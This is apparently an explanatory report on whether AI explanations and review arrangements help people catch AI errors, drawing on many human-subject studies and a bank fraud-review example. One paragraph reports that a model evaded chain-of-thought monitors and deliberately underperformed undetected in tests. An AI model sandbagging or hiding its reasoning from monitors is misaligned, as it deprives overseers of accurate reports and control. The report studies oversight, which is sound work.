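Even a map that passes can mark the right region while the model misidentifies what is there. Suppose two grids matter in a hospital's model for detecting pneumonia. One detects hazy patches and has a weight of 2. The other detects the edges of medical tubes and has a weight of 1, because many of the sick patients in the training data had a chest drain.

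| Scan | Hazy patch | Tube edge | Heat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patient with pneumonia | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2 × 0.6 + 0.1 = 1.3 |
| Patient with a chest drain | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2 × 0.1 + 1.1 = 1.3 |

Grad-CAM gives the same colour to the same part of the lung in both scans. A doctor might conclude that the model found disease in both, although in the second it mostly detected the tube. Summing the grids discards the information that distinguishes the two cases. Showing them separately wouldn't necessarily help, because a real network can have hundreds or thousands of grids and none has a label such as "hazy patch".

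A heatmap is more informative when it marks an irrelevant part of the image than when it marks a relevant one. If it highlights the hospital's name in the corner of a chest scan, the doctor has good reason to distrust the result, but if it highlights the lung, the doctor still has to examine the lung and judge what is there.

### Why these maps fit AI agents poorly

An AI agent may take dozens of steps before it proposes an action that needs a reviewer's approval. Suppose an agent reads a customer's emails, searches the bank's records, writes notes for itself, and proposes freezing the customer's account at step 40. Attribution methods typically explain one generated token at a time. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) describes how a method calculates scores at each step and then combines them, and warns that methods can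 distribute their scores very differently across the steps.

A map for the word "freeze" might point to a note from step 12 that describes the customer as a confirmed fraudster. The reviewer then needs another map to find out where that note came from, and might eventually discover that the agent misread an email at step 3. Attention weights also can't explain errors that happen outside the model, such as a database search returning the wrong customer's record.

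The amount of data is another obstacle. If the agent writes 5,000 tokens and each can attend to at least 10,000 earlier ones, every attention head produces at least 50 million weights. Together, 1,152 heads produce more than 57 billion.

Even accurate scores wouldn't show the agent's plan. If the plan is to freeze the account, wait a day and then close it, a map of the word "freeze" doesn't show the closure. The scores can help with narrower questions, such as which email most influenced a decision. An investigator could then remove that email and run the agent again in a test environment, preferably several times, because agents don't always take the same steps.

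An agent's written reasoning, often called its chain of thought, can state a plan but may leave out what actually drove the action. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with the company's GPT-6 Astra model, acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them during sabotage tasks. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. The company found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary text, and says Astra is less likely than Sol to break safety rules overall. Fortune (2026) reports that safety experts worry about the longer-term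 effects of Astra's "looped" design, in which a model can pass information through the same layers repeatedly before it writes anything. They fear that other companies will extend the technique until people can't read a model's reasoning at all. A reviewer can still check the claims in written reasons. If the agent writes that the customer confirmed the fraud by phone, the bank should have a record of the call.

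## Experiments on whether explanations help reviewers catch errors

An explanation that leaves out most of what a model computes can still lead a reviewer to the right document, and reviewers may ignore an explanation that is perfectly faithful. Researchers can't learn how often either happens from proofs and tests on models, so they have run experiments in which people receive AI advice with or without an explanation.

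### What a sound experiment needs

An experiment on explanations needs a comparison group that sees the AI's advice without the explanation. If the comparison group gets no help at all, the experiment can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the advice. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled experiments of both kinds. People who had AI advice with an explanation outperformed people working alone by 0.52 standard deviations and people who had only the advice by 0.09.

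Experimenters also need to know which advice is wrong and to report results separately for right and wrong advice. For example, a bank reviewer might go through 100 proposed freezes, 20 of them wrong, with only the model's score, and then go through a similar set with a SHAP chart as well.

| | Wrong freezes blocked (of 20) | Correct freezes blocked (of 80) | Decisions right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
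| Score only | 10 | 8 | 82% |
| Score and chart | 6 | 2 | 84% |

The reviewer trusts the model more with the chart. Accuracy goes up because most of the model's proposals are correct, but the catch rate falls from 50 to 30 per cent. If an experiment reported only accuracy, the chart would look like a success.

Experimenters often include a much larger share of wrong advice than the one in 20 of the bank example, because they would otherwise need a huge number of cases. People who keep running into errors have good reason to keep checking, so they probably catch a larger share of errors in experiments than they would at work.

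### Eight kinds of SHAP chart against none

The experiment most like the bank's situation is part of Oliveira e Silva and colleagues' comparison of eight Shapley formulations. In it, 37 people completed 3,735 case reviews. For each case, they could see the model's score, how that score ranked among others, and the underlying data. Most cases also came with a bar chart and a few automatically generated phrases based on it. Participants judged whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing.

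The researchers randomly assigned the eight versions of the explanation, or no explanation, without telling participants which version they were seeing, and kept the layout the same. Each participant worked with more than one version, so the researchers could compare each person's results across versions, which makes a small sample more informative.

Only five of the study's 37 participants were professional fraud analysts, although many of the others knew machine learning well. One of the five datasets contained real card payments, and the other four were public datasets on loans, home-equity credit, incomes and the health of pregnant women.

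The table gives odds ratios, where 1 means the same odds as with no explanation. The 95 per cent intervals in brackets are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Version of SHAP | Being right | Reporting higher confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline of zeros | 1.04 (0.71–1.52) | 1.20 (0.94–1.53) |
| Baseline of averages | 1.05 (0.71–1.55) | 1.49 (1.16–1.91) |
| Uniform random values | 0.84 (0.58–1.22) | 1.02 (0.79–1.31) |
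| Marginal | 0.76 (0.53–1.09) | 1.11 (0.87–1.42) |
| Marginal, each feature drawn separately | 1.19 (0.81–1.74) | 1.20 (0.92–1.56) |
| Conditional | 0.99 (0.68–1.44) | 1.58 (1.23–2.02) |
| Counterfactual | 1.02 (0.69–1.50) | 1.55 (1.20–2.00) |
| Only cases with chosen scores | 0.79 (0.54–1.15) | 1.30 (1.02–1.65) |

No version reliably changed accuracy. Three versions raised confidence substantially, and a fourth did so by a smaller and less certain amount.

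The intervals for accuracy are wide. If people are right 80 per cent of the time without an explanation, the version with the best estimate, which draws each missing feature separately, could put their accuracy anywhere from about 77 to 87 per cent. For the ordinary marginal version, the range is roughly 68 to 81 per cent. Either chart might therefore make a difference that a bank would care about. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found no reliable improvement, which is a weaker result than their statement that explanations "fail to improve" performance.

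The marginal version had the lowest estimated accuracy of the eight, even though it has the best theoretical case for use by reviewers. That may be chance, but it is a reason not to assume that a stronger theoretical case makes a chart more useful.

None of the technical measures of explanation quality tested was associated with higher ratings for clarity or confidence, and participants tended to be less confident when a chart concentrated the attribution on a few features. Practice made participants faster but no more accurate. The five professional analysts did about as well as everyone else, but that is too small a group to say much about the profession.

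### Is higher confidence a sign of automation bias?

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues interpret higher confidence with unchanged accuracy as a severe risk of automation bias. This goes beyond their evidence, because the published results don't separate right scores from wrong ones and so can't show whether people accepted more of the wrong ones. A reviewer can become more confident while overriding the model. Higher confidence can also be an improvement, for example when someone is right nine times out of ten but initially reports weak confidence.

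The further the model's score was from the truth, the less likely people were to be right, and this affected their accuracy much more than any explanation did. People may have been relying on the score, or the cases the model scored badly may have misled them too. They were somewhat less confident on those cases, so they seem to have had some sense that something was wrong.

The worry is still reasonable in an organisation that relies on reviewers to pass doubtful cases to someone else. A bank reviewer who feels unsure may phone the customer or ask a colleague. If a chart removes the doubt without improving the decision, the reviewer may do neither. The experiment didn't test this, because participants had to decide every case themselves. The researchers have released all 3,735 measurements, so others should be able to work out how often people accepted wrong scores with and without a chart.

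### Two earlier experiments with fraud analysts

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Belém and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment with fraud analysts, real transactions and a model already in use. The analysts reviewed transactions using the data alone, the data and the model's score, or both plus an explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter. They were more accurate with each type of explanation than with just the data and score, but they were most accurate, and slowest, with the data alone.

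A company selling explanations could truthfully advertise the first result, but the second would matter more to a bank deciding whether to show its reviewers the score at all. The second result suggests that the explanations offset only part of the harm caused by showing the score.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024) repeated and extended this work in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*. They dropped some of the experiment's simplifying assumptions to bring it closer to analysts' real work, and reached very different conclusions, finding no evidence that the explanations added anything useful. Several researchers took part in both studies, so the group was correcting its own earlier work. Together with the 2026 results, this study leaves little support for the idea that a standard SHAP chart noticeably improves fraud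 analysts' accuracy, though a modest benefit remains possible.

### What happens when the advice is wrong

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the whole exceed its parts?*, asked people to judge whether reviews of beers and books were positive, and to answer questions from a law-school admission test. Participants received advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations didn't increase that gain. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. The AI models predate today's large language models, which would make far fewer mistakes on such tasks.

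Guo and colleagues reanalysed the beer and book results. The four kinds of explanation, including one written by experts, changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points compared with showing the AI's answer and its confidence. They also estimated how much the explanations could have added to what people's own decisions already reflected. Most could have added almost nothing, so participants had little to gain by reading them more carefully.

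Gains were much larger in an experiment by Lai and Tan on spotting fake hotel reviews. A heatmap of the words that influenced the AI raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7, and the two intervals overlap. People were poor at spotting fake reviews on their own, so anything that made them follow a better-performing AI more often would have improved their results. The random heatmap acts as a placebo, and its effect suggests that much of the benefit came from having an explanation at all. In a bank, a feature-attribution chart that worked this way would also lead reviewers to approve more of the model's mistakes.

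Showing people exactly how a simple model works can also make them worse at catching its errors. In *Manipulating and measuring model interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) report a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two or eight features. Some participants could see the model's inner workings, while others saw only its prediction. Those who saw the workings of the two-feature model were better at guessing what it would predict, but no better at following it when that would have helped. Seeing the workings also made people worse at noticing and correcting large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information. The model was a basic statistical formula whose workings were fully visible, so an unfaithful explanation can't be the reason.

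### Doctors and biased models

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether a heatmap that marks something irrelevant makes doctors distrust the model. In their randomised study, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, published in the medical journal JAMA, 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed the causes of breathing failure in written cases that included chest X-rays. Some of the AI advice came from deliberately biased models, such as one that favoured heart failure whenever the patient had a high body mass index. Clinicians assigned to the explanation group also saw heatmaps, and the biased models' heatmaps marked parts of the image that had little to do with the diagnosis.

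| What the clinicians saw | Accuracy compared with no AI |
| --- | --- |
| Standard AI | +2.9 points |
| Standard AI with heatmap | +4.4 points |
| Biased AI | −11.3 points |
| Biased AI with heatmap | −9.1 points |

Without AI, clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. Biased advice lowered this by 11 points, and the heatmaps recovered about 2 of those points (interval −2.7 to 7.2). The heatmaps may have helped slightly, but most of the harm remained. This is some of the best evidence on the question because the participants were professionals and the study reported results for good and bad advice separately. However, the cases were hypothetical, and a clinician with a real patient could examine them or order another test.

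Vered, Livni and colleagues, in *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, found a similar result using a simulated radiology task and Coloured Trails, a research game in which players use coloured chips to cross a board. Explanations didn't reduce automation bias and sometimes increased it, but they made people faster and often more accurate. This is similar to the bank example, where the chart raises accuracy but lowers the catch rate. A hospital with a long queue of scans might accept that trade-off if the missed errors were minor.

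Explanations can also change who is harmed by the remaining mistakes. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) had people use AI advice to guess someone's occupation from a short biography. When the explanation highlighted words linked to gender, participants overrode more of the advice that fitted gender stereotypes. When it highlighted words that seemed relevant to the job, they followed more of that advice, including when it was wrong. Neither kind of explanation helped them tell good advice from bad.

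This is a problem for anyone who uses explanations to check for discrimination. A bank's loan model may not use sex but still rely on job titles that are much more common among women. Its SHAP chart would then show an ordinary-looking bar for "occupation", and a loan officer might trust the model more on the applications where it is unfair.

### What the pooled results add

Haag's meta-analysis is the most favourable broad evidence for explanations. It covers 33 studies from 27 articles, with 7,706 participants in the comparison of AI advice with and without explanations. The average gain from explanations was 0.09 standard deviations (95 per cent interval 0.01 to 0.16). If people's accuracy scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, that is about one extra correct decision in 100. The result didn't depend on any single study, and Haag found no sign that researchers had left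 disappointing results unpublished.

The gain was larger in studies that Haag rated as having a higher risk of bias. Haag checked, for example, whether researchers had described how they assigned people to groups and whether they had dropped participants afterwards.

| Risk of bias | Average gain from explanations |
| --- | --- |
| Low | 0.05 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
| High | 0.28 |

In the studies with a low risk of bias, the interval runs from −0.04 to 0.14, so there may be no gain. Only four of the 33 studies had a high risk of bias, but excluding them lowers the overall estimate to 0.07, with an interval that just includes zero. A small average benefit is plausible, but a large one is hard to reconcile with the better studies.

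The average gain was 0.11 for feature attributions such as SHAP charts, 0.07 for example-based explanations (which show similar cases) and −0.02 for counterfactual explanations. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, so they give a bank no reason to expect that replacing its SHAP charts with counterfactuals would solve the problem.

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments and compared people working with AI to whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. On average, the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations. Adding an explanation made no significant difference, although about half of the results came from set-ups that had one.

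The two meta-analyses are compatible, because an explanation may help a person slightly while the pair still does worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that human-AI combinations tended to gain when people were better than the AI at the task and to lose when the AI was better. This favours reviewers who have relevant knowledge the model lacks.

Neither meta-analysis shows whether explanations help reviewers catch errors. Haag measured the share of all decisions that people got right, which can rise even as reviewers catch a smaller share of the AI's errors. He also excluded experiments in which the same people worked both with and without explanations, so a study designed like that of Oliveira e Silva and colleagues would not have qualified.

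### Explanations that nobody reads

One reason for the weak results is that people often don't read explanations. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) discovered this by accident. Their participants predicted whether university students in Portugal would drop out, once before and once after seeing the AI's suggestion. To test attention, the researchers hid an instruction in the explanation for one student, telling participants to choose the wrong answer. Of the people who took this test, 87 per cent missed the instruction, even though they had passed an ordinary attention check.

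The participants were paying attention. Their final choices were right 72 per cent of the time, up from 66 per cent for their first choices. Those who decided quickly did about as well as those who took longer. But the AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases, or 73 per cent, so someone who always agreed with it would have done just as well.

People took only about half as long to make their final choice when the AI agreed with their first one. The hidden instruction was in an easy case where the AI had agreed with everyone, which helps explain why so few noticed it, and Spillner and colleagues admit that they hid it too well. Still, skipping the explanation when nothing seems wrong is a particular problem for reviewers. A reviewer has little reason to study the chart when a freeze looks right at first glance and the model also proposes it, but some of the most dangerous mistakes are wrong proposals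 that look right to the reviewer.

Participants paid more attention to longer explanations, but these seemed mainly to make the AI more persuasive. Among people without experience of AI who read a text explanation, 77 per cent switched to the AI's answer when it was right and 73 per cent did so when it was wrong. Across all 283 participants in the analysis, including those given no explanation, the figures were 48 and 34 per cent.

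These comparisons are exploratory. Spillner and colleagues tested the text explanations and bar charts in a later round with a different AI, so the change of AI may account for some of the difference. Online participants also have less at stake than professionals.

### Explanations as a sign of competence

A reviewer who reads the explanation may mainly conclude that the system is competent. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether 12 used cars were worth more or less than $15,000. About half saw SHAP explanations with the AI's advice. The original model was 98 per cent accurate, so the researchers altered some of its input data to make it produce clear mistakes.

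Matschak and colleagues counted how often people gave up a correct first answer for the AI's wrong one. Participants who saw explanations found the AI more transparent, which was associated with fewer such switches. But people who found the AI transparent also considered it more competent and gave it more of the responsibility for the decision, and both were associated with more switches. The explanations seem to have helped people spot bad advice but also to have made them less inclined to look for it. The researchers found no comparable effects on how often people corrected their own mistakes by following good advice.

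However, the researchers randomly assigned only the explanation. They measured trust and responsibility with a questionnaire after the 12 tasks, so some people may have reported trusting the AI because they had already followed it.

The same thing could easily happen at a bank. The software draws an equally neat chart for every account freeze, including the wrong ones, but a reviewer who sees these charts might reasonably assume that somebody has checked the reasoning.

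### Misreading the chart

Some people study the explanation carefully and still misunderstand it. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists use SHAP and another explanation tool to look for problems in a dataset, and then surveyed 197 more. Few could correctly describe what the tools' charts showed. Many trusted the tools too much, and some took the mere existence of a chart as a sign that the model was ready for use.

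A short training course may therefore not be enough for bank reviewers.

Simplifying the chart doesn't always solve the problem either. A chart with 54 bars is too much to take in, but cutting it to three can make a complicated decision look obvious. Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants and concluded that both very technical and overly simple explanations can reinforce misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI.

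### Avoiding inconvenient explanations

People may also prefer not to know what an explanation would reveal. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers and decided on real $10,000 loans from an American lender, using an AI's default predictions. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised women or non-White borrowers, participants became more likely to override its most profitable recommendation.

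When their bonuses depended on loan repayment, participants still wanted the AI's predictions but avoided the explanations. This avoidance weakened when the explanations were described as purely financial or left out the borrowers' demographic details. Participants appear to have been avoiding information that might have made them choose between fairness and money, rather than simply trying to save effort.

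If a bank pays loan officers according to repayment and lets them choose whether to open an explanation, few of them may therefore open it. The bank could display the explanation automatically, but the experiment with the hidden instruction showed that people can still ignore what is on the screen. Changing the bonus would address the motive more directly.

### When explanations do help

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) found clear benefits in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, which reports five studies with 731 participants. People had to find the correct exit from a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI. One type of explanation was a line tracing the AI's route. If the suggestion was wrong, the line passed through a wall, so people could check the suggestion by following the line instead of solving the maze.

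In easy mazes, the explanation made little difference, because people could solve the maze almost as quickly as they could check the route. In hard mazes, it reduced overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute this to people weighing effort against benefits when they choose between trusting the AI, checking its answer and doing the task themselves. People check more when checking takes little effort compared with the alternatives. Explanations that were harder to follow reduced overreliance less, and people overrelied on the AI less when the reward for a right answer was larger.

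The maze is an unusually favourable case because a line through a wall proves that the answer is wrong. A SHAP bar for "first payment to an overseas payee" does not show whether the payment is genuine, so the bank reviewer still has to search the customer's messages. That might take ten minutes, when only 2.4 are available. A link to the note about the house purchase could cut the search to a few seconds. It might raise the catch rate far more than calculating the bars more exactly, even though it does not explain how the model reached its score.

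This supports Fok and Weld's view that explanations help when they let people verify the answer. Guo and colleagues object that an explanation can also help when it doesn't let people do that. For example, a warning that the model is often wrong about customers who are moving abroad doesn't settle whether a particular account freeze is correct, but it can prompt a reviewer to look for information the model lacks. The practical advice is similar under both views, since the reviewer has to look at evidence beyond the score.

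Chan's second experiment offers some support for combining explanations with reviewers' own information. Explanations improved decisions when they complemented information that only the participant had. But participants undervalued these explanations, apparently because they didn't think through how to combine them with what they already knew. So reviewers may need to practise on examples. A bank could show them a freeze based mainly on an overseas payment, then the customer's note, and ask what the two together imply.

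An explanation can also help when it exposes a fault that anyone can recognise. Chan's loan officers understood what it meant to penalise women, and Schoeffer and colleagues' participants noticed highlighted words such as "she". The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study had a harder job, because they had to realise that a marked area of an X-ray was irrelevant and that this made the diagnosis suspect. But even an obvious fault doesn't show that a particular decision is wrong. A loan model that uses sex improperly will still reject some applicants who can't afford the loan.

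A bank can test with fairly little effort whether its charts could help reviewers catch wrong freezes. Guo and colleagues recommend first testing people without explanations to see what they already know. The single reviewer in the earlier example approves 932 freezes a week, 20 of them wrong. Analysts could collect several months of such approvals, recheck them, and test whether the charts for the wrong ones differ consistently from the rest. If they don't, studying the charts more closely won't help reviewers find the wrong freezes, and the bank would do better to give them the customer's messages.

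## Experiments on how the review itself is arranged

A bank can change how its staff review each freeze without changing the explanations they see. It can send each person fewer requests, hide the model's score until they have formed a view, or plant wrong freezes in the queue to see who notices. The room for improvement depends on how well people review without any help.

### One dangerous command among routine requests

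Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study with Claude Code. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run even if the tester approved it.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, blocked the command. Auto mode, the automated check that Anthropic offers in place of manual approval, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Testers blocked about 17 per cent of commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, while the automated check did equally well throughout. This looks like approval fatigue, although testers who get through 50 requests in one session may also be the ones who click fastest.

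The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the automated check let through. Requiring approval from both the tester and the check would have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent, about half a percentage point more than the check alone. The formula for dual sign-off gives a correlation of only about 0.09 between the testers' misses and the check's. The testers added little mainly because they blocked so few commands of any kind.

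Anthropic sells the product that did better, and it published catch rates but not how many harmless requests the testers or the software blocked in the study. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake couldn't damage their own projects. But the commands were clearly dangerous, and people would presumably catch fewer subtle ones.

The result concerns small approvals that come one after another. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents, so people object to some larger requests. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. A bank reviewer with 1,000 similar freezes a week is probably closer to the testers' situation. At the testers' catch rate, the reviewer would block about 7 of the 50 wrong freezes.

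### Biased advice and wrong readings

Reviewers can also pass on a system's faults even when they don't approve everything it recommends. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, most of whom work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, studied 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024). The professionals chose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a small loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

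About a third of the professionals chose without AI, and the rest got advice from one of two systems. The "fair" system ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic" one used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The screen showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade, and the researchers told users of the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

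The professionals followed the two systems equally often. Without AI, they had favoured women and Germans. The fair system removed the preference for women but not for Germans, and the generic system replaced the preference for women with one for men.

This happened even though the professionals gave the advice little weight. When the system graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no influence. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a computer's advice, rather than automation bias. That fits the low rate of agreement, but the advice still changed which gender benefited. A manager checking for rubber-stamping would have seen frequent disagreement with the system and might have concluded that oversight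 was working.

In interviews with 13 of the participants, people said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. A warning about discrimination doesn't settle what a loan officer should do if the employer also rewards following the score.

When advice is simply wrong, the harm can be much larger. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. With correct ratings, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80 per cent of the time. With wrong ones, the least experienced were right 20 per cent of the time, the moderately experienced 25 per cent and the very experienced 46 per cent. The study didn't test the radiologists without advice, so it can't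 show how many of these cases they would have got wrong by themselves. But even the very experienced group missed more than half of the planted mistakes, so it is risky for a hospital to rely on seniority as protection.

### Judging before seeing the advice

One remedy is to make people think about a case before they see the recommendation, because someone who sees a proposed freeze first may look mainly for reasons to agree with it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways to counter this, which they called cognitive forcing. Their 199 participants chose replacements for ingredients to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. One group had to decide first and could revise their answer after seeing the AI's advice. A second group had to wait before the advice appeared, and a third saw it only on request.

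Forced reflection reduced overreliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation immediately. But participants gave the worst ratings to the versions that reduced overreliance most, so an organisation should expect complaints and attempts to skip the step. The benefit was also greater for people with a high "need for cognition", which Harvard's engineering school describes as enjoying and being motivated by analytical thinking, so forced reflection may be least useful to the reviewers who most need help.

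A reviewer's first judgement protects against a wrong recommendation only if that judgement is right. Participants in Spillner and colleagues' study spent only about half as long on the final choice when the AI agreed with their first answer. A bank reviewer who at first mistakes the activity behind a wrong freeze for theft would probably take the model's agreement as confirmation and move on.

Recording the first answer is still useful because the bank can see how the advice changes it. Suppose a reviewer's first answers would block 30 of the 50 wrong freezes, but the reviewer approves 8 of those 30 after seeing the scores. The bank then knows that the scores are leading the reviewer to miss wrong freezes, which it couldn't learn from a log of final decisions.

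Hiding the model's recommendation is harder at the bank than in an experiment. A case enters the reviewer's queue only if the model scores it above 0.90, so the reviewer knows what the model recommends even when the score is hidden. The bank could mix in accounts that the model didn't flag. This would take reviewers' time, but it might also uncover some thefts that scored below the threshold.

### Evidence without a verdict

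An organisation can leave out the AI's verdict, rather than delay it, and show only the evidence that the AI found. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They asked online workers to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. For each sentence, an AI assistant had searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and reached a verdict. The researchers could show or hide each of these parts.

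The main comparison covers 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence, which are the cases a system with selective review would send to people. The assistant's own verdict was right on about 60 per cent of them.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
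| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | Clearly lower than with no assistance |

The full output helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong, so it didn't reliably improve accuracy overall. The quotations were the only form of help that improved accuracy when the AI was right without reducing it when the AI was wrong. The difference between 64.0 and 61.5 per cent could be due to chance, so there is no evidence that quotations made people better at catching the AI's mistakes.

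Jain and colleagues suggest this is because an assistant can find the right web page and still draw the wrong conclusion from it, and a person who sees only the page isn't misled by that conclusion. A reviewer at the bank could likewise avoid being misled if the software showed the customer's note about a house purchase but not the model's conclusion that the payment is fraudulent. This wouldn't work if the software failed to find the note.

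Quotations also improved a combined system in which the AI decided the sentences it was confident about and people decided the other 280. With quotations, the system was right 91.3 per cent of the time, compared with 89.3 per cent when people had no assistance and 87.7 per cent for the AI alone. But the system used the majority vote of several people on each sentence. When people saw the quotations, the majority was right on 84.5 per cent of the 280 hard sentences, while individuals were right on about 75 per cent. A bank that used a single reviewer should expect a smaller gain.

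By a later round, the same pool of workers had become much better at the task, and quotations no longer made a reliable difference. Seeing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than when they worked unaided. Assistance that helps new staff may hinder experienced staff, so the bank would need to repeat its tests as reviewers gain practice.

### Arguments for and against

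Another option is to present the arguments for both sides. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, tested this on reports of illegal content, which the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to accept from users. The 450 participants looked through a mock social media feed and reported illegal posts under the right section of German criminal law.

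One group worked without AI. A second saw a single suggested section with a short rationale. A third saw arguments for and against several sections, with none selected in advance. Each person in the two AI groups reviewed one illegal post with correct assistance and one with a planted error. In the third group, the error was stronger arguments for the wrong section.

| | One suggestion with a rationale | Arguments for and against |
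| --- | --- | --- |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Right when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The 28-percentage-point gain is among the largest that any change to the screen has produced. It was greatest when the planted error was plausible and close to the right answer, the kind of error that misled people most. The 4.7-point loss when the AI was right could be due to chance, but Sekwenz and colleagues couldn't rule out a loss large enough to matter.

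The trade is more worthwhile the more often the AI is wrong. If both differences are real, arguments for and against produce more right answers only when the AI errs in more than about 14 per cent of cases. If the same differences held at the bank, where 5 per cent of freezes are wrong, reviewers would each week catch 14 more wrong freezes, block 45 more correct ones and need about nine extra hours in total. A bank that considers a wrong freeze several times as bad as a missed theft might accept that. The calculation is only a rough guide, because choosing between sections of a criminal code is a different task from approving or rejecting a freeze.

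The cause of the gain is also unclear. The two AI groups differed both in whether they saw opposing arguments and in whether the software had selected an answer for them, so removing the preselected answer might have been enough. In Jain and colleagues' study, people who saw AI arguments both for and against a sentence's accuracy did no better than people without help. The opposing arguments didn't mislead them when the AI's usual verdict was wrong, but they also didn't help when it was right.

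All participants in the illegal-content study had to give reasons for their reports. Trained raters found the reasons no better with either kind of AI help than without it. In the group given a single suggestion, more than half still chose a wrong section when the AI was wrong. So requiring reviewers to write down a reason, as Singapore's IMDA suggests for high-risk actions, doesn't seem to give much protection if the software has already supplied one.

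### Leaving out the polished rationale

A language model can write a fluent rationale for almost any recommendation. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested how such rationales affect people who screen ideas for funding. Researchers from Harvard Business School, the University of Washington and MIT Solve, which funds social innovation, had 72 experts and 156 other screeners judge 48 real entries to a health equity competition. Some decisions had no AI help, some came with a GPT-4 recommendation to pass or fail the entry, and some came with both the recommendation and a written rationale.

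With either kind of AI help, screeners were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry. The rationale made no difference on objective criteria, which screeners could check. On subjective criteria, it made them follow the recommendation 12 percentage points more often, and this held equally for experts and the others. Lane and colleagues stress that the rationale doesn't reveal how the model reached its answer, since the model generates both as plausible text.

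The extra agreement didn't make the decisions better. A conference version of the study, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, found that people made better decisions with either kind of AI help than alone, but that adding a rationale to the recommendation brought no further improvement. In the 2026 version, however, as Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, recommendations alone improved decisions but recommendations with rationales did not. People who read the rationales were more likely to reject entries that a panel of experts thought should go forward, and less likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong.

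That panel had four members, according to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary of the research by the consultancy Okoone. Their opinion of an early idea is a weaker standard than a confirmed theft or a biopsy, and some of the rejected entries may really have been poor. The change between the versions suggests that the comparison with unaided people depends on how the researchers analysed the data. In both versions, rationales increased agreement without improving quality.

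Okoone adds that the researchers think rationales could suit fraud detection, where an organisation may prefer cautious decisions. For account freezes, caution would mean guarding against theft. A persuasive paragraph in favour of freezing would make reviewers more likely to approve the freeze, including when the customer is innocent.

If the bank leaves out the rationale, the reviewer loses a possible lead. The bank can preserve the lead without the persuasive argument by displaying only "first payment to this payee". It can store the full text in case an auditor or the customer later needs an explanation.

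### Why rare errors are harder to catch

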